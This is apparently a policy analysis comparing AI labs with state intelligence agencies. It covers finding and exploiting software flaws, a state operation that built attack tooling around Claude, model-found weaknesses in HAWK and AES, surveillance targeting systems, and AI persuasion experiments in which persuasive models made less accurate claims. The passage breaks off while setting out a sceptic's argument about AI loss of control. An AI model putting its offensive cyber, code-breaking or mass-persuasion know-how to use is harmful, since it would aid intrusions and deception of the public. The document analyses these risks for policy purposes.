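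States can also lose their access to a network, although no public study measures how fast this happens. A victim may replace a computer, dismiss a bribed employee or notice odd traffic. Defenders can also use AI to search their records for signs of an intruder, which is slow work for people. If such searches became good and cheap, access that once lasted five years might last only months. States would then lose some of the advantage that existing access gives them, which a new zero-day can't replace.

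### Rob Joyce on both sides of the question

Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit and later its cybersecurity work, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any living person. He thought that with enough computing power it could find a way into essentially everything, and that adversaries would have similar abilities within 18 months. He warned that security programmes that still assume attackers have limited talent and time are already behind.

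This strongly supports the view that general models lead at finding flaws, because Joyce was comparing Mythos with practitioners and had managed some of the best. But he now advises companies on security, which gives him a reason to sound the alarm, and his article doesn't cover secret exploit stockpiles or network access.

He had made a different point in a 2016 conference talk, while he still ran the hacking unit. He said that state hackers seldom need zero-days to get into large corporate networks, because persistence and focus are usually enough, and that his team succeeded by taking the time to know a network better than the people who had built it.

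The two statements are compatible. Models may have overtaken agencies at finding zero-days, while agencies rely on zero-days less than outsiders suppose. If so, a lab's lead in finding flaws reduces a state's power less than one would expect from the number of flaws the lab finds.

Joyce has also described a Chinese government-backed operation that split an attack into small steps and built a system around Anthropic's Claude to carry them out, from mapping the target to taking its data. Joyce (2026) said in *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* that it worked. The operation fits the joint view, although Anthropic had not authorised it, unlike the NSA's reported arrangement with the company's engineers.

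### Whether agencies will spend what they have

Intelligence agencies save some zero-days for important targets. If they and other owners of secret exploits expect defenders with AI to find the flaws soon, they may decide to use the exploits now. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a post by a writer without a background in security, made this argument shortly after the Mythos announcement. Such a rush could cause a wave of intrusions before the fixes arrive.

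Suppose an exploit is worth 10 points to an agency today and 30 points in a crisis five years from now. If the chance of losing it is 5.7 per cent a year, it has a 75 per cent chance of still working in the crisis, so waiting is worth 22.5 points on average. If the chance of losing it is 50 per cent a year, waiting is worth only about one point. With these values, the agency should use the exploit now if the annual chance of loss exceeds about 20 per cent.

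The post also gives reasons why this might not happen. The models may find flaws other than the ones agencies value, in which case the loss rate hasn't changed much. A crisis may be worth far more than three times as much as a routine operation. If it were worth 1,000 points, waiting would still be better at a loss rate of 50 per cent a year. An agency that expects to have a strong model of its own may care less about losing old exploits, because it can make new ones.

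An agency might also quietly use an exploit to set up long-term access to many networks, then keep that access after the flaw is fixed. This would turn a stockpile that is losing its value into access that might last longer, and it would be hard to see from outside. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank expects intelligence agencies to lose sources as companies fix the flaws, and to rush to replace those sources with the help of their own AI.

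Public evidence doesn't yet show agencies rushing to use their stockpiled exploits. In its early November warning, the NCSC noted that experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in fixes. Three weeks later it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Agencies using their stockpiles would have exploited new weaknesses. But the NCSC was describing incidents that victims had noticed and reported, so it may have missed attacks by agencies careful to avoid detection.

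### Who leads at each stage

| Stage | What labs' models have shown | What states have | View that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Thousands of zero-days, at falling cost | Specialists and stockpiles of unknown size | Labs lead |
| Building an exploit | Working exploits within hours for some flaws | Tested exploits, perhaps including the hardest kinds | Labs lead, with some doubt about the hardest targets |
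| Getting into a chosen network | Simulations with a favourable start, and some poorly protected real systems | Existing footholds, human agents and tampered products | States lead |
| Moving through the network | Success in a protected simulation with nobody watching | Experience against live defenders | Neither clearly; a joint system looks strongest |
| Staying hidden | Very little public evidence | Access that has lasted for years | States lead |
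| Achieving the effect | Obtaining one password in a simulation | Knowledge of the target and legal authority | States lead, or a joint system |

States are likely to keep their advantage in the lower half of this table longer than in the upper half, partly because nobody has tested models there yet. A few good experiments could change that assessment.

AISI could start with Zero Energy, fix the router, place the models outside the network, and have a skilled team watch for intruders. The models would have to break in and stay for several weeks while the team replaced machines and changed passwords. If they succeeded, the states' advantage would shrink to human agents, tampered products and the access states already have. If the team removed the models within a day, patience and stealth would look like separate skills that the models haven't yet learned. AISI would need to give experienced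 human hackers the same test, since the team might remove them too.

For the upper half, an agency could compare its own secret list with the flaws that labs have made public. If it held 40 Linux kernel flaws of the kind OpenAI was looking for, and 20 of them were among the 948, it would have lost half of that stock in a single run. It could also estimate that the kernel contained about 1,900 such flaws in total, since the run had found half of the agency's sample. That estimate assumes that the agency and the model search independently, but they probably favour some of the same code.

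If only one of the 40 turned up, the same calculation would give almost 38,000 flaws. But it would be more likely that the agency knows how to find flaws the model misses, in which case its stockpile would be much safer than it looks from the public numbers. Agencies can make this comparison every time a lab publishes a batch of fixes, and they have probably started doing so.

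## Signals intelligence: intercepted data and code-breaking

Signals intelligence agencies depend on finding useful messages or suspicious people in a huge mass of intercepted data, and on breaking codes. These two abilities have little in common. Only someone with the intercepted data can practise searching it, but anyone can work on breaking a cipher whose design is published.

### Seven couriers among 55 million phone users

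SKYNET was an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records covering about 55 million people for al-Qaeda's couriers. The public knows about it from slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The records included who called whom, when, and where the phones were. The software looked for habits such as travelling often or swapping SIM cards, using a random forest, a well-known public technique that combines the votes of many simple decision rules.

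The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from, according to Ars Technica's 2016 analysis of the slides. The agency trained the software on six of them and had it look for the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. When the software was set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of everyone else. More training data lowered this to 0.008 per cent.

In a population of 55 million, even a rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag 99,000 people, and a rate of 0.008 per cent would wrongly flag 4,400. Suppose 1,000 of the 55 million really were couriers. The better version would find 500 of them and flag 4,400 other people, so about one flag in ten would be right. If there were only 100 couriers, about one flag in 90 would be right.

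Even these rates are unreliable. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has given evidence in war crimes trials, told Ars Technica that there were too few known couriers to train and test a model properly. There were only seven, so finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The lower false-alarm rate amounts to about eight people in the sample of 100,000. The seven couriers may also have been in contact with each other, which would make the seventh much easier to find than a courier from an unconnected group.

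One slide showed a very high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda. He travelled to meet militants because he reported on them, so his phone records probably did look like a courier's.

The slides describe a search for couriers, not how anyone chose targets for strikes, so they don't support Ars Technica's suggestion that such errors might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. The harm done by a list of 4,400 innocent people depends on how it is used. An agency might reasonably use it to decide whose records an analyst should read next, but using it to decide whom to bomb would be terrible.

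### Lavender

In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender reportedly gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

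According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were right, and then let staff rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was male.

If 10 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 flags were wrong, it wrongly flagged 3,700 people, or about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's residents, which is almost the same false-alarm rate as SKYNET's worse result. But militants made up a far larger share of the people in Gaza than couriers did in Pakistan, so nine in ten of Lavender's flags would be right, while nearly all of SKYNET's would be wrong.

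The 90 per cent figure also depends on the definition of a militant. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of Lavender's mistakes as correct identifications.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. The army and the officers agree that the tool existed but disagree about what it did and how far people relied on it. The army has an obvious reason to play down the tool's role. The officers' accounts are detailed and largely consistent, but outsiders can't check them against the army's records.

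### A language model trained on intercepted Arabic

In March 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages. Much of the material came from Palestinians in the occupied territories. The unit wanted a system like ChatGPT to answer questions about the people it was watching.

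It had a good reason to train its own model, because the commercial models of the time had learned mostly from formal written Arabic and had trouble with the dialects people speak on the phone. A former intelligence technologist who worked on the project told a conference in 2024 that the project needed "psychotic amounts" of data. The collection reportedly came to about 100 billion words. Reservists who worked for American technology companies in civilian life helped build the model.

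The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reports contain no test results. The army would not answer questions about the model. It said that it used various methods to stop terrorism but could not discuss particular tools, and that trained staff took part throughout the intelligence process.

Unit 8200's model is the clearest known case of an agency training a language model on intercepts, and no lab could have collected the same data. BloombergGPT had a similar advantage in finance and lost it to general models. A newer general model might handle spoken Arabic as well as Unit 8200's does, and the unit could then use it to search the intercepts without training it on them. This might also be safer, because a model trained on millions of conversations can invent a link between two people, and an analyst may have trouble tracing the claim to its source. If the model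 instead retrieves the original messages, the analyst can read them.

The NSA also seems to think its own archive and specialists are not enough, since its deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all the companies' models. For intercepts, the evidence favours combining a state's data with a lab's model. States are clearly the first to use AI on this material, but the public evidence that they use it reliably is weak.

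### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

General-purpose models have become good at code-breaking very quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its Mythos Preview model found. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

The first was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or a software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone built a large enough one. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency.

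HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that an attacker could find. Mythos found one after about 60 hours of work. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second copy found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher supervising them was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the project.

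Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, or 18 billion billion. Mythos's attack takes about 2<sup>38</sup>, or 275 billion, which a computer can finish in hours. Breaking the larger versions is still far from practical. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the original security, but HAWK's small size was much of its appeal.

The second attack was on AES, the cipher that encrypts most internet traffic once two computers have agreed on a key. The version Mythos studied scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and the attack works only if the cipher is cut to seven. Researchers often study weakened ciphers, as Biham and Shamir did with DES. Earlier attacks on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos found a calculation whose result is the same for all 256, so the attacker doesn't have to try them. This made the best known attack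 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is still impractical because the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

The HAWK result is much more important, because it probably ends a serious candidate's chances of becoming a standard, while the AES result modestly improves on work from 2013. Neither required fundamentally new mathematics. For HAWK, Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than the experts had, which suggests that other systems with few reviewers may have similar weaknesses.

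Public-key systems are also a more promising target for AI than ciphers like AES. Mathematicians know only a few problems that public-key systems can be built on, and these have a neat structure that an attacker might exploit, whereas the designers of a cipher like AES can make it as messy as they like.

For now, checking a result can take longer than finding it. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The NSA employs many cryptographers who could check results like the AES attack, so it might get more from a model like Mythos than the model's own developer does.

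### From private disclosures to a public warning

Anthropic had shared its July results with the US government before publishing them. In the following months, the labs found things they did not publish. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told Trump administration officials in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

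This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the labs to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) publicly told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and it called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, however, the NSA said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

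Some equipment stays in use for decades, and its owners may be unable to change its built-in cryptography. A weakness in that cryptography is therefore a good reason not to buy the equipment now, even if nobody can exploit the weakness this year.

The warning was vague enough to cause confusion. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, on which some of the new standards depend. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA had left those standards unchanged. In its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It also suggested that RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key might do as a stopgap.

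The NSA's recommendation of a longer key makes a complete break of RSA unlikely, since a longer key would not help against one. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key systems. An attack that makes keys weaker than expected for their length, as Mythos's attack did to HAWK, would fit both the NSA's recommendation and Prince's warning. That is a guess, because neither the labs nor the government has published the method.

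*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said on 3 December that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that unpublished findings from the labs had prompted the warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, as telling the newspaper that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He also said that it posed no immediate threat.

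OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed the main points in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

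### Whether the labs stopped

The joint statement does not mention a pause or a request for one. It describes new safeguards to keep the companies' models, including internal ones, from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. None of this shows whether the companies' own researchers had stopped.

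*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic paused this research in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that described a narrower request. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. A lab that did this could accurately be described as having paused the research or as continuing it.

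The dates conflict too. Wheatley places the NSA's order in the week before the public warning, too late to explain a pause that began in October. The *Times* account, which describes a request some weeks earlier, fits better. The agency might also have asked informally in the autumn and given a firmer instruction later.

The NSA may go further. According to Wheatley, it is considering making researchers get security clearances before they continue, and it wants to see any new code-breaking discoveries first. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign and might have to give up their own projects. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If so, the American labs could lose their lead during a long pause.

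### Who leads in code-breaking

Two labs seem to have independently discovered serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography, as people who expect general-purpose models to lead would predict. This is the best evidence so far that companies can match or overtake intelligence agencies in a field the agencies once dominated. That evidence would be weaker if the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept quiet, as GCHQ did about public-key cryptography and IBM did about the attack that DES resisted.

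The request to pause does little to settle this, because an agency that had just learned of a weakness would want time to protect its own systems, while one that had been using it for years would want to keep others from finding it. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it could have either reason, or both.

Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slightly better evidence, because Britain and the United States share a lot of signals intelligence. But he may not know everything the two countries' code-breakers know, and he couldn't reveal it if he did.

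If the labs had to show the NSA their findings first, their lead in mathematics would also be less useful to them. They would still make the discoveries, but the agency would decide who else could learn of them and when, and could use the discoveries in the meantime.

### Why recorded traffic matters

The ability to break the internet's encryption would be more useful to an intelligence agency than to an AI lab. The agency may have years of encrypted messages that it recorded in the hope of reading them later, while the lab would have almost nothing to read. The NSA says that America's adversaries are already recording messages for this purpose.

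The key exchange that Williamson devised at GCHQ shows how an old recording can become readable. Suppose the public numbers are 3 and 17. One person picks a secret number, also 3, raises the public 3 to that power to get 27, and sends the remainder on division by 17, which is 10. The other picks 5 as a secret number, raises the public 3 to that power to get 243, and sends the remainder, which is also 5. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder on division by 17, and both get the key, 6.

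An eavesdropper in 2026 records the 10, the 5 and the encrypted message that follows, but can't work out either secret number. (Anyone could with numbers this small, but real ones have hundreds of digits.) In 2030 someone discovers a fast way to get from 10 back to the secret 3. The eavesdropper raises the recorded 5 to the third power, divides by 17 and takes the remainder, 6, as the key to decrypt the message. Someone who learned the same method but hadn't kept the recording would have nothing to decrypt.

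Switching to better encryption in 2028 would not have protected that message, only those the two people sent afterwards. President Trump's June order gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to finish the switch, according to Matishak and Martin. Other states can keep adding to their archives until then.

An attacker who learns to forge digital signatures can send a machine a false software update, but the forgery works only until the machine's owner replaces the old signature method. An archive of old traffic doesn't help with this, though existing access to a network might.

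Breaking each key may also be expensive, since the labs told officials that they would need a lot of computing power. If it cost $1 million per conversation, even a rich agency could read only a few thousand of the billions it had stored. Encryption usually hides what people say but not who contacted whom and when, so the agency could use phone and internet records to choose which conversations to read, much as SKYNET did to look for couriers. Each false alarm would cost $1 million, so if only one flagged conversation in ten was worth reading, each useful one would cost $10 million.

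China and any other state with an archive of intercepted messages could also use a weakness that an American lab found, if they stole the method or discovered it themselves. Although the American government can ask its own companies to keep quiet about it, it can't delete the American messages that other countries have already recorded.

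## Influence operations run by states

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, at home or in another country. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines an operation as covert if its organisers hide who they are or what they want. For example, an operation is open if an embassy publishes an article under its own name, but covert if it attributes the article to an invented professor.

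Outsiders can study persuasion more easily than code-breaking or jamming, because they can pay volunteers to talk to a model and ask their opinions before and after. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how persuasive companies' models are, but much less about whether states' campaigns change anyone's mind.

### The cognitive domain in Chinese military thought

The Chinese military has an especially broad idea of influence. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) describes a new concept of psychological warfare that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was developing. The concept covers using information to affect how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to decisions in war. It would include persuading Taiwanese voters that America would abandon them, or tricking a general into holding back troops.

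*PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) found that PLA researchers also write about "social media warfare". They see social media as a place where opposing sides fight, as well as a way to distribute propaganda.

These writings are evidence of what the PLA wants to do, but not of what it can do. The terms are also vague. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025) notes that people don't agree on what cognitive warfare means, or even whether a cognitive domain exists.

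### Five jobs in a campaign

Suppose a government wants people in a neighbouring country to oppose a new naval base. It has to write messages, choose who to target, run fake accounts, spread the messages, and find out whether opinions have changed.

A chatbot can write an influence operation's messages in any major language. Anyone can use public posts to choose an audience or buy adverts aimed at particular groups, though a state may also have stolen records. Criminals, including the romance scammers whom OpenAI regularly bans, also run false accounts. Spreading the messages takes followers, money for adverts or an outlet willing to publish them, and many states have their own broadcasters. Shares are easy to count, but only surveys can show whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

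None of these jobs strictly requires a state. But a state can pay for years of work without making a profit, and its officials can approve deception that might get a company sued or prosecuted. It can also send police to critics' homes.

### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

One of the best-documented campaigns needed no advanced AI. In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to cast doubt on Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that fit this description. According to Truthout's *US Ran Covert Anti-Vax Campaign Early in Pandemic to Discredit China*, the campaign ran from 2020 to mid-2021, before ChatGPT existed.

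Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the campaign's impact was impossible to measure. But Sinovac's vaccine was the only one available in the Philippines at the time, so even a small effect could have led to deaths. The campaign mainly required a willingness to impersonate people and put their health at risk.

The US military has since looked for better tools. In 2024 The Intercept reported on a wish list in which American special operations forces asked for technology to create online personas that could pass as real people. Like the Pentagon's purchases of general models, the request suggests that these forces had no good version of their own.

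### The GoLaxy documents

Some of the strongest claims about AI propaganda concern GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a state research institute. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. He and Benson, a political scientist there, published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The files described in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* show how GoLaxy would collect millions of pieces of social media data, build psychological profiles, and use generative AI to run fake people tailored to its targets. The files list 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found plans for campaigns to divide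 Taiwanese society.

In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) was more cautious. Other researchers had found that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing.

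GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each fake person had to post from a single device with a stable internet address and keep to one time zone, which made it harder to run thousands of them. Ohlberg also points out that Chinese companies in this business mostly serve domestic agencies. The authorities can delete posts they dislike in China, but usually not on Western platforms. Language models do help with another problem, the shortage of skilled staff who know foreign languages.

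GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on elections, according to a *New York Times* report archived by the AI Incident Database. It then removed references to its national security work from its website. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so many of them predate the best language models for this work. The company claimed to serve Chinese intelligence and the military, but Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

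Ohlberg's reading fits the evidence better. No one has published measurements of a GoLaxy campaign's effects, and a company trying to impress clients is unlikely to have invented its difficulties with Facebook.

### What state operators do with ChatGPT

OpenAI can see what operators type into ChatGPT, which sometimes includes their own progress reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had also experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that they could run on their own computers.

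In mid-October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month the user was asking it to polish a report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The refusal can't have delayed the operators by more than about two weeks.

The campaign reached almost nobody. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. In another report, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments. The unit had little reason to understate its own reach.

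The operators claimed more success at harassment. They said they had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but did not confirm the reason. Other reports described officers posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives in China. Tactics like these rely on fear, so a more persuasive chatbot would add little to them.

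Russian operators also used ChatGPT, with one account producing articles about African politics. Many of these appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. The name was on 53 articles, while the operation's most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. Getting articles into real news outlets worked better than building a new audience.

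A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and asked ChatGPT for seven short posts in one request. Six accounts on X each published one of the posts. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The posts were not identical, but the same model wrote them all at the same time, so audience size probably explains most of the difference in views.

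Later cases look similar. In June OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. The August case involved Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

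OpenAI has a commercial interest in American debates about AI, which may affect which cases it publicises. It can also report only on operators who use its products and get caught. A careful agency could run an open model on its own computers, and its campaign would never appear in these reports.

### Experiments on persuasion

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by about 9 points, and the best combination of methods would have moved them by an estimated 16.

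| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Having a second model choose each reply, with open models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Training with ten times more computing power | 1.6 points |
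| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies and a second model picked one. The second model had learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A state or a political consultancy could do the same without help from a frontier lab.

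Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, even though the claims became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling a large Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

Newer models can also be more persuasive than professional material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling the models to use facts made some more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so, which means an operator can't rely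 on the same instruction for every model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with stronger human persuaders. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models shifted them by about 13. Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation.

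States often want people to act, and changing their opinions doesn't necessarily achieve that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A government trying to start protests abroad might therefore have more success seeking out sympathisers than arguing with opponents.

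### Getting anyone to listen

All these volunteers were taking paid surveys. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing tax with a stranger on X. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that campaign adverts cost $50 per 1,000 showings and that one showing in 2,000 persuades someone, or $100 per persuaded voter. Generating an AI conversation cost about 5 cents. If conversations persuaded 20 people in 100, as in the tuition experiment, the computing would cost about 25 cents per person persuaded.

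But the operator also has to get people to talk. If that cost $20 a person, the total would be about $100 for each person persuaded, the same as for the adverts. If only 5 people in 100 changed their minds outside a survey, the total would be about $400 for each. An operator who already has a large audience can avoid much of this cost, which helps explain why Rybar's followers mattered more than its posts.

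### What a state adds

There is no public evidence that any state has a more persuasive model than AI companies have. Chinese police teams tried DeepSeek and Qwen, Russian operators used ChatGPT, and American special operations forces looked for suppliers. A state could secretly train a more persuasive model, but it would not need secret data, since anyone can pay volunteers for the necessary conversations.

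Stolen personal data probably helps less with mass persuasion than the GoLaxy files might suggest. In the *Science* experiments, no method of tailoring arguments to a person added more than one point. But those methods used people's stated opinions and details such as age and party, not their private messages. An agency that had intercepted an official's messages might do much better at influencing that official, especially through blackmail. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) describes another use, in which AI profiles large numbers of people and flags potential threats before dissent emerges. Profiles may be more valuable for finding critics to intimidate than for changing their minds.

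The freedom to deceive may help a state more by letting it disguise who is speaking than by letting it make false claims. Making up facts did not make Llama more persuasive, but the Pentagon's posts would probably have been less convincing if readers had known their source.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI companies' chatbots every week. The researchers who tested the debaters point out that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A government that could dictate what a popular chatbot tells its users would have less need for fake accounts. AI companies lead in persuasive skill and may lead in reach, while states lead in intimidation and are more willing to impersonate people.

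*InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses real content from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed accounts to test whether operators could use commercial models for influence operations. If the models usually helped, states would have little need to build their own. To find out whether a state's own model was better, researchers would have to obtain a copy, perhaps through a leak, and test it in the same survey experiments as the commercial models.

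Social media companies could test the effect of real campaigns. When X or Meta removes a network of false accounts, it can tell which real users saw their posts. It also removes some accounts earlier than others, partly by chance, so researchers could survey people who saw many of the posts and similar people who saw few. If the groups' opinions clearly differed, and by more than ordinary adverts with the same text could achieve, false identities would give states an advantage that the laboratory experiments miss. If the groups hardly differed, the 50,000 posts that one Chinese unit counted probably had little effect on opinion.

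## Do narrow military capabilities bear on loss of control, or only on misuse and escalation?

Drones that find tanks and software that jams radars can obviously kill people. It is less obvious that they make anyone more likely to lose control of an AI system. Sceptics can make their case in three steps:

1. To escape its operators' control, an AI system must plan across many kinds of task and resist attempts to correct it.
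2. A radar jammer or a vehicle detector does neither.
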